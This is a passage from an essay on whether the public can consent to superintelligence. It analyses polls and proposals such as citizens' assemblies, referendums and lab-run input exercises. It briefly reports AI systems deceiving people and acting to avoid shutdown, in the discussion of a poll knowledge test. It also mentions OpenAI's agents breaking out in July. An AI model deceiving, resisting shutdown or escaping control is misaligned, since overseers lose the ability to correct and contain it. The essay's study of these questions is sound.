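But medical trials have protections that superintelligence would lack. In 2006 six healthy men in London took an experimental drug called TGN1412. They received one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals, but all six were in intensive care within a day. They survived, and regulators then advised researchers to wait longer between dosing the first volunteers, so that they could see a bad reaction in one before giving the drug to the rest. Nobody outside the trial was in danger. Volunteers can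 also leave a trial at any time, although leaving doesn't remove a drug they have already taken. Superintelligence might expose everyone in the world to the risk at once, with no way to withdraw.

Medicine also has a rule for people who cannot consent, such as those whose hearts have stopped. Since 1996 US regulators have allowed some emergency research on these patients, but only if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research offers them some prospect of benefit. Researchers must also consult the community the patients will come from, so doctors don't decide alone even when individual consent is impossible. This rule would be hard to apply to superintelligence, because most of the people at risk are healthy and able to give or refuse consent.

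The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main real example is having a child, and she also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love their new lives, but they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm doesn't tell a human much. If people can't know what a new life would be like, and would judge it by different values once they had it, they can't weigh it against the old one in the usual way. Paul suggests that they can still choose based on whether they want to find out what it is like.

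A world with superintelligence could change people in both ways, and the vampire problem would be worse. If everyone said afterward that they were delighted, this might be because life was better, because their values had drifted, or because a very persuasive machine had convinced them. People today therefore can't justify building superintelligence by predicting that everybody will be grateful later. Paul's solution also suits a personal choice better than a collective one, since people may choose to become vampires to find out what it is like, but may not force others to find out.

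People can understand the worst outcome of building a superintelligence better than the best one, and they don't need to experience extinction to have a reason to avoid it. Their ignorance therefore makes it harder to agree responsibly than to refuse. Similarly, volunteers for a medical trial have to understand it before joining, but they can decline without understanding it. Declining can still be a mistake, and when a majority declines on behalf of everyone, patients who would have accepted lose their chance as well.

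The difficulty of understanding such machines weakens the experts' claim to decide more than the public's. Experts know far more than other people about how today's models work and fail, and voters would be foolish to ignore them. But their claim to decide for others rests on understanding better, and no one would understand the aims and plans of an incomprehensible machine. The public's claim rests mainly on having to live with the consequences, which people would have to do whether or not they understood the machine. Ignorance does weaken the argument that a larger group would decide better, because people can't pool knowledge that none of them has.

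If superintelligence may not be built because nobody can give informed consent to it, the same rule would have forbidden farming and printing. The first farmers could not have foreseen cities, and nobody who bought an early printed book understood what printing would do to religion and politics. But both changes came slowly enough for people to respond, and neither could have killed everyone within a few years.

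People might therefore agree to AI development one step at a time, as long as they understood the worst that each step could do and could still refuse the next one. Such consent could cover much research, including tests on models much more capable than today's, but not a step that might leave people unable to refuse anything afterward.

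## What the public says when asked

Pollsters have asked the public whether to build superintelligence, mainly in the United States, where most respondents say they oppose building it under present conditions. It is harder to tell how firmly they hold that view or what they would give up for it.

### Polls about superintelligence itself

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, released the best-known poll in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then disagreed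 about how it should be developed.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| No answer in any of these groups | About 4% |

The Institute's headline figure of 64% adds the first two rows together, so it combines supporters of a permanent ban with people who would accept a safe machine. Its other headline figure is less fair. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) puts support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5%, but this leaves out people who would let companies keep developing AI through normal business processes, as they already do. Including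 them brings support to 16%.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes people who would let companies carry on as usual and people with no clear view. Counting the same way, one could also say that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban.

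In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute tested wording closer to its Statement on 1,004 likely voters. *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 69% agreed superintelligence "should be prohibited" until both scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Another 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure. A principle requiring an off switch for powerful AI had more support, at 83%.

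People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, which may have raised the 69%. The word "prohibited" may have lowered it. In an American experiment published by Donald Rugg in 1941, 62% of people said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them.

In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 64% found among adults in general, because this poll covered only registered voters and asked different questions. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute found that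 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

The left-leaning polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, an option only 30% chose in the 2025 poll. Some people may have changed their minds within a year. But the bill would also temporarily pause other advanced AI, and voters had to accept or reject the whole package.

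### Polls about speed and control

Several news organizations polled Americans about AI in September and October 2026, after Anthropic employees warned of extinction and the heads of AI companies called for slower development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters poll in which 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' call for slower development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the ABC News and Washington Post poll, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)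 covers Politico's.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development or continue it? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 US adults | How should AI development proceed? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
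| AP-NORC | October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

Answers to questions about danger vary widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certainly would. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. But a newspaper that accurately reported only one of these figures could make fear of extinction seem either common or rare.

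Americans seem to have become more cautious about AI, though by less than the raw poll figures suggest. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in 2023, and the AP-NORC poll found 64% in 2026. But 19% of the 2023 respondents were uncertain, compared with almost none in 2026, and excluding them raises the 2023 figure to about 60%. The Fox News polls are better evidence of a change because they repeated the same question. They found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025.

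Warnings of extinction may not have caused that rise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argued that people avoid reminders of death. The paper predates the much louder warnings of September 2026.

### Why the answers seem to conflict

Majorities oppose building superintelligence, yet most Americans don't want to stop AI. A person can hold both views because AI includes programs people already use and would miss, such as those that translate menus and read X-rays. People can oppose superintelligence without giving up any of these, just as they can oppose cloning people without wanting to close fertility clinics.

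Poll results also depend on the choices offered. Suppose that 20% of people want to stop AI, 50% want to slow it and 30% want to carry on as before. In a poll that offers all three choices, 20% will choose to stop. If a poll offers only a pause or continued development, the people who want to slow AI have to pick one. If three in five of them pick the pause, 50% of the public will appear to want a pause. Politico offered roughly this two-way choice, and 48% chose the pause.

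Mentioning China in a poll question doesn't necessarily make people less cautious. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Similarly, 73% of people in the Reuters poll thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred staying ahead.

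But neither question required people to accept that caution might put their country behind. When pollsters mention that risk, opinion is more divided. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) found the British public split over whether to develop AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead. In Politico's 2026 poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). So the answers to the first two questions are better evidence that people value safety than that they would accept their country falling behind for it.

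### Outside the United States

Politico's pollsters asked the same question about a pause to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted development to continue. The Greek news site To Pontiki reports that in several of these countries, more people would accept falling behind in AI than would reject it if their country acted more responsibly. These five countries and the United States have only about 8% of the world's people.

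Europeans may be less settled in their views than these results suggest. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know. Half of Americans thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Dessewffy concludes that the public wants rules more than bans.

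The largest international surveys ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) covers 36 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, but not China. In the typical middle-income country, 31% were more concerned than excited about AI and 13% were more excited, while many felt both. In the typical rich country, the figures were 40% and 14%. Gallup's results are more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in the West. People who feel both hopeful and worried can be counted as either positive or negative, depending on how the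 question is worded.

Public First also polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. This shows that people outside the West also worry about AI, but someone can worry about losing a job to AI without having any view on superintelligence.

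No nationally representative survey appears to have asked people in China, India or any African country whether anyone should build a superintelligence. More than half of humanity lives there. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review that draws mainly on North American and European surveys, warns against assuming that people elsewhere share those views. People in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they disagree with their government's plans.

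### What sponsors want to hear

Several of the polls about superintelligence come from groups that want stricter limits on AI. A sponsor can get a result that helps its case by choosing the questions, without falsifying anything. For example, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) leads with the finding that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but few people would say they didn't want one.

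In February the Future of Life Institute asked voters to choose between two statements. One combined human control of AI with privacy and the protection of children. The other was that "markets should decide what works" and that AI progress should move fast. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but the poll had no option for those who wanted both child protection and fast progress.

AI companies also have an interest in the answers. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google, which sells AI and has as much reason as a campaign group to prefer some questions to others. Pollsters can check whether respondents find their questions slanted. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that its respondents thought the survey leaned, if anything, in favor of AI, though very few of their written comments were positive.

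News organizations also found plenty of caution in their polls, so sponsorship can't explain all of it. But they asked mostly about AI in general, so their results don't confirm the campaigners' figures for superintelligence. University researchers have asked about the morality of creating AI at all. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 49.5% of US adults disagreed that creating AI is wrong, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible.

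### Whom people would trust to decide

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the top three, and the companies building it came fourth. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI in general, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Fox's choices did not include scientists, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

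Neither poll shows much support for leaving the matter to politicians. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party on AI. In the Institute's February poll, 69% preferred a statement that the public should guide big decisions about AI's role in society. That statement also opposed monopolies and called for sharing AI's benefits widely, so the poll doesn't show how many people chose it because they wanted a say.

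### Quick answers and considered ones

People often answer a poll in seconds, and they will give opinions on things they know nothing about. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. Many people have had little reason to think about superintelligence. In the typical middle-income country in Pew's survey, 28% had heard nothing at all about AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) says that opinion "may still be taking shape".

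Some answers in the Institute's 2025 poll look hasty. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until AI is proved safe had 64%. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both, though they might have been willing to accept either. Respondents also rated reasons not to build superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Some probably thought extinction too unlikely to count, while others may have missed the word "not".

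Adding detail to a poll question can change the balance of opinion. In 2023, when the AI Policy Institute asked Americans about the pace of AI, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. On a more detailed version of the question, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favor speeding up.

People who know more about AI may be more cautious about it. Bryson Gillette tested its respondents with 16 questions on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% said nobody should ever build superhuman AI or that it must first be shown to be safe, compared with 64% of those with moderate scores and 49% of those with low scores.

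People who scored higher on the test of AI knowledge were more cautious, but they were also older and better educated, so the result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people cautious. The test also gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether people had heard the alarming news. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people who work in AI. Those who work in AI may know something that other people don't, or they may support development because they like their jobs.

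The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gets closer to a considered opinion by giving people a short briefing and the arguments on each side before asking what they think. It surveyed 1,202 adults about regulating AI in the summer of 2025. Steven Kull, the program's director, concluded that Americans were wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". This suggests people can still support regulation after hearing the case against it, though the survey was mostly about uses of AI that already exist.

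The best test of public opinion is to poll the same people before and after they study a subject. In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies brought random samples of their customers together for a weekend to read about energy, question experts and talk to one another. The share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. Few such polls have been done on superintelligence, and opinion could move either way. Some people would learn for the first time that experts take the risk of extinction seriously, while others would learn that a superintelligent machine might cure a disease they have.

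## Ways of letting more people decide

Polls measure what people want but give them no power over what happens. In September 2026, while most Americans were telling pollsters that AI should slow down, President Trump and the heads of the frontier labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies regulate themselves, and notes that it did not come from a public vote or a decision by Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports, modeled on the organization through which American stockbrokers police themselves. A government agency oversees that organization, but Austin thinks the labs' version is unlikely to get an overseer.

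People have tried or proposed many ways to give the public more say over AI. These differ in whether participants decide if anyone should build a superintelligence, or only how AI should behave. They also differ in whether the result binds the people who would otherwise decide, or only advises them.

### A scale for handing over decisions

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels, inspired by the one engineers use for self-driving cars. When an organization such as a lab could make a decision alone, the scale measures how much of that decision it has handed to a process in which the participants count as equals. Here is the scale applied to training a superintelligence.

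| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lab decides alone |
| 1 | A public panel gives advice, and the lab decides what to do with it |
| 2 | The panel's decision takes effect unless the lab vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's decision binds the lab |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically, for example whenever a lab plans a model above a set size |
| 5 | The public also controls when such panels meet and what they may decide |

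The levels measure only how much power a process has, so a high level doesn't mean the process is good. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, is at level 4 for individual posts because its rulings are binding and routine, but nobody designed it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a bad process more power can be risky, since everyone is then bound by its decisions. Before moving a process up the scale, they would check whether the participants were representative, were well informed and had time to deliberate, and whether the organization could legally bind itself.

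They think only some decisions should be handed over. In their view, the moral case is stronger when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. A chatbot's default tone fails the opt-out condition, because users can usually change the setting or use another chatbot. Building a superintelligence would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. A lab might still object to the cost, though a worldwide assembly that cost $100 million would equal only about 13 hours of Anthropic's bills for purchases and leases, which average about $190 million a day over a year.

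| Method | Whether to build, or how? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Public input run by labs | How | 1 |
| Citizens' assemblies on AI so far | How | 1 |
| A standing citizens' council (proposed) | How | 4 for government purchases, 0 for other models |
| Legislatures | Either | 5 in principle, 0 until they act |
| Binding referendums | Either | 3, or 4 if a law triggers them |
| UN panel and talks between governments | How, so far | 0 |

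These placements are debatable, especially for legislatures. Congress can take over the decision about superintelligence whenever it has the votes, and can change the procedure for making such decisions. But the labs keep making the decision until Congress passes a law.

### Public input run by the labs

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, while software groups people who vote alike. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing statements they considered duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Researchers kept those with enough support in both main opinion groups, merged similar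 ones, and rewrote them as training principles.

Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine of the social characteristics tested. The difference was especially large for disability, perhaps because participants had emphasized accessibility more. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

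This exercise is good evidence that ordinary people can help write sensible rules, but it gave participants no way to object to building the machine. Each principle had to be a rule the model could use to choose between two responses, and "don't build this" is not such a rule. The organizers invited only people who had recently both talked and read about generative AI, because unscreened participants in the pilots had been confused. This left out the people who knew least about AI, and the exercise also excluded everyone outside the United States.

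OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public decision-making, but said the results were not intended to be binding, at least for now. Teams had to work on how AI models should behave, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice. The company encouraged questions that needed more than a simple yes or no, which steered teams away from asking whether to build superintelligent machines at all.

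In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries and asked them to rank four responses to each prompt. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's published rules. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to adopt changes to more fundamental rules.

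The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 program and thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she also complains that Anthropic wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution with a small internal team, some outside experts and the model itself. The company had shown it could ask far more people. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they used AI for and what they hoped it would do.

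Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, has the more basic objection that the labs never ask whether to build superintelligent machines at all. In November he publicly asked Dario Amodei whether any country's public would agree to let AI improve itself if asked through a citizens' assembly or a national referendum. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published.

Lovely is right that better rules for a chatbot do nothing for people who don't want anyone to build its successors. A lab could ask the public whether to build them, publish the answer, and promise to follow it if its rivals did too. It could do this even if it thinks that asking can't settle the matter because its rivals would carry on if the public told it to stop.

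### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly selected people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Belgium convened one on AI in February 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that organizers drew 60 people from 16,000 invitations. The participants wrote a report with nine key messages. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, from Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU, summarizes the messages as a call for a responsible and ambitious approach that leaves nobody behind.

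The panel had little chance to affect the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, more than two months before the citizens first met. Press Club Brussels Europe noted that the panel was worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not sufficiently address either. Democracy Technologies explains that assemblies like this one usually guide legislators instead of writing laws.

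A civic assembly on AI met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, in spring 2026. Jillian Youngblood, who runs the organization behind it, told the local-government writers Barrett and Greene that her staff mailed 15,000 letters. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. Five foundations funded the assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the work, and calls it the first civic assembly on AI policy in the United States. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that 29 participants worked for about 40 hours over three weekends.

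Residents of Snohomish County considered how the county government should use AI, and whether it should use AI at all. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they made 35 recommendations, which council members said they would consider adopting into law. This is a choice about whether to have a technology, but it covers only one county's offices.

Both assemblies left out nearly everyone invited. Organizers can select volunteers to match the population's age, gender and home district, but people who give up three weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbors in other ways. A small group can also be unrepresentative by chance. If 55% of a county favored a proposal, a random group of 29 would start with a majority against it nearly 30% of the time. Discussion may correct this if people change their minds for good reasons, but a close vote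 in a group of 29 is weak evidence of what the county thinks.

Even a much larger assembly would suit some tasks better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using assemblies to decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later to review whether institutions acted properly. Diagnosing a technical accident requires specialists who can work quickly. Officials also have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do.

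An assembly could set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe from superintelligence and leave experts to judge whether a machine stays within that limit. But experts' estimates range from below 1% to near certainty. The assembly would therefore also need a rule for when they disagree, which might matter more than the limit itself. For example, it could forbid anyone to build the machine until the most worried of several independent evaluators is satisfied.

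Governments can also ignore an assembly after promising to listen. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149 they produced, and his government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. Participants had expected a process close to level 3, but it turned out closer to level 1.

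### A standing council and a global assembly

Kevin Frazier, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, wants to give ordinary people a regular role with some power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from submissions by labs, researchers and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the candidate constitutions for gaps and dangers but would not choose among them.

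Labs could ignore the council if they were willing to give up federal contracts that required one of its constitutions. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the approved models. This seems plausible for a chatbot that a lab wants to sell. But the contract requirement would do little about a superintelligence that a lab kept for its own research, and the council could not decide against building one. People outside the United States would have no seats on the council.

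Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want a global citizens' assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so one leaves only after losing trust in the others. Landemore and Tang think the labs and the two leading governments would also prefer a shared slowdown to a race, if each could be sure the others would slow down. Inspectors would provide some of that assurance, and an assembly independent of the labs and governments would act as a witness that all sides could believe.

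Suppose a government values a safe shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival will too, and a trusted witness could raise its confidence above that. But if racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 12, the government would race whatever it expected the rival to do. President Trump's talk of winning suggests he sees it this way. In that case, the assembly might help more by changing what voters and leaders want than by reassuring them that the other side will slow down.

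An assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole world would include about 178 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans. It would represent humanity far better than any existing body that deals with AI. But the American government might not defer to an assembly in which Americans had 4% of the seats, and members from China might not feel free to disagree with their own government. No such assembly on AI exists. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that people were setting up a permanent global assembly, but that it would begin with climate change.

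In her earlier essay, Landemore suggests starting faster. AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, if anything, and what it should never do. Participants would then debate the results with one another online. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and a final global assembly could amend or replace the earlier drafts. The final text would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though governments that ignored it might lose access to joint research or chips.

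Unlike the labs' own exercises, these questions let people say that they don't want superintelligence at all. But the companies would run the first stage themselves, and their models would summarize the answers. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. She would use several competing models and report regional disagreements instead of averaging them out. Independent researchers would still need to see the raw answers. About a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and they would be left out until the later stages.

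### Elections and legislatures

Elections already give voters a binding way to influence AI policy. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason voters turned against the Republicans.

That still gave voters only an indirect say. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and cut taxes might have had no candidate who supported both. And because hardly any candidate won or lost mainly on superintelligence, the new Congress can't easily claim that voters told it what to do.

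Congress could decide whether to build, as the bill from Sanders and Casar shows. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat voted for it, they would still need four Republicans. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong bill is unlikely to get that many votes unless something shocks people at least as much as OpenAI's agents did by breaking out in July.

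Congressional committees can make lab employees testify under oath about which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety test results. Congress can also fund AI testing through budget bills that a president would find hard to veto. These steps would give voters and legislators more information for deciding whether to build superintelligent machines.

Voters can't replace the president until November 2028, and Wiblin reports growing evidence that labs could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. When elections are held may therefore matter as much as who wins them. Children, and nearly everyone who was not an American citizen, had no vote in November.

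Some people think that elected governments should regulate AI and that labs shouldn't run their own democratic processes. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and that some governments are undemocratic. This is a good case for doing both. But a company that changes its mind can usually withdraw a promise it made to the public, unless it has bound itself legally, whereas courts can still enforce a law against it.

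### Referendums

A referendum could ask people about superintelligence separately from issues such as taxes or immigration. No country has held one on this question. The Daily Maverick column that complained about the lack of public consent also called for a vote, though its author admitted having no idea what to put on the ballot paper.

Voters could rank three options: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban until specified people had confirmed that specified safety conditions were met, and no ban. Those whose first choice lost could still influence which of the other two won. "Should we build superintelligence?" would be a poor question to put to voters, because people who would accept a safe machine in 2050 but not a rushed one in 2027 could honestly answer either way, and the winners would then argue over what the vote had meant.

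Ireland has used a citizens' assembly to prepare a question for a referendum. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge spent five weekends discussing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, a parliamentary committee considered the proposal, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%. By then the public had heard the arguments for over a year. The decision applied mainly to people in Ireland, who could later reverse it by another vote.

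The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, but California voters can pass state laws by ballot measure, and most of the leading American labs have their headquarters there. A ballot measure could therefore regulate these labs without action by Congress or the president. However, labs might move their training elsewhere, Congress might override the state law, and California's roughly 23 million registered voters are about 0.3% of the people at risk.

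### International bodies

The UN has begun to build institutions that include every government. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, reports that all 193 member states set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment on July 1, 2026. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI followed in Geneva a week later. The dialogue is meant to turn the panel's evidence into guidance for policymakers.

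Neither can tell a lab to stop. Ordinary citizens are also largely absent, because governments and experts do most of the talking. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to the UN's process, and on July 31 it published recommendations for the next dialogue. The UN's process still includes many more countries than June's G7 summit, where, as Finlay recalls, the heads of technology companies sat at a table with the leaders of seven rich countries while the rest of the world looked on.

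Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to a November 2026 announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. These are mostly rules about how to build AI rather than whether to build it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That commitment, if taken seriously, would rule out building any machine that nobody knew how to control. An agreement in the G20 would be more useful than one without the United States and China, which are both members. But Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam, which together have more than 500 million people, are not.

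Talks between the United States and China involve the fewest people and could have the largest effect, because together the two governments could halt nearly all frontier training. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have not yet publicly discussed whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Nearly four in five people live in other countries, and people in China can't vote their government out. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, objects to letting a handful of companies and two governments set the terms. An agreement between the two governments might still protect everyone who had no say in it.

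### What biologists tried

Biologists have faced a similar decision about their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that spliced together genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and to postpone the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines the next year.

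A few lawyers spoke and journalists watched, but the scientists largely decided among themselves. The organizers also left biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. The following year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to judge the same research.

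Asilomar shows that experts can pause voluntarily and that their colleagues may go along. No known epidemic came from the work, and officials later relaxed the rules. The danger turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, so the case gives little evidence of how well they would have handled a large one. Most of them also worked in universities on public money, so a funder could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but the frontier AI labs have no such funder.

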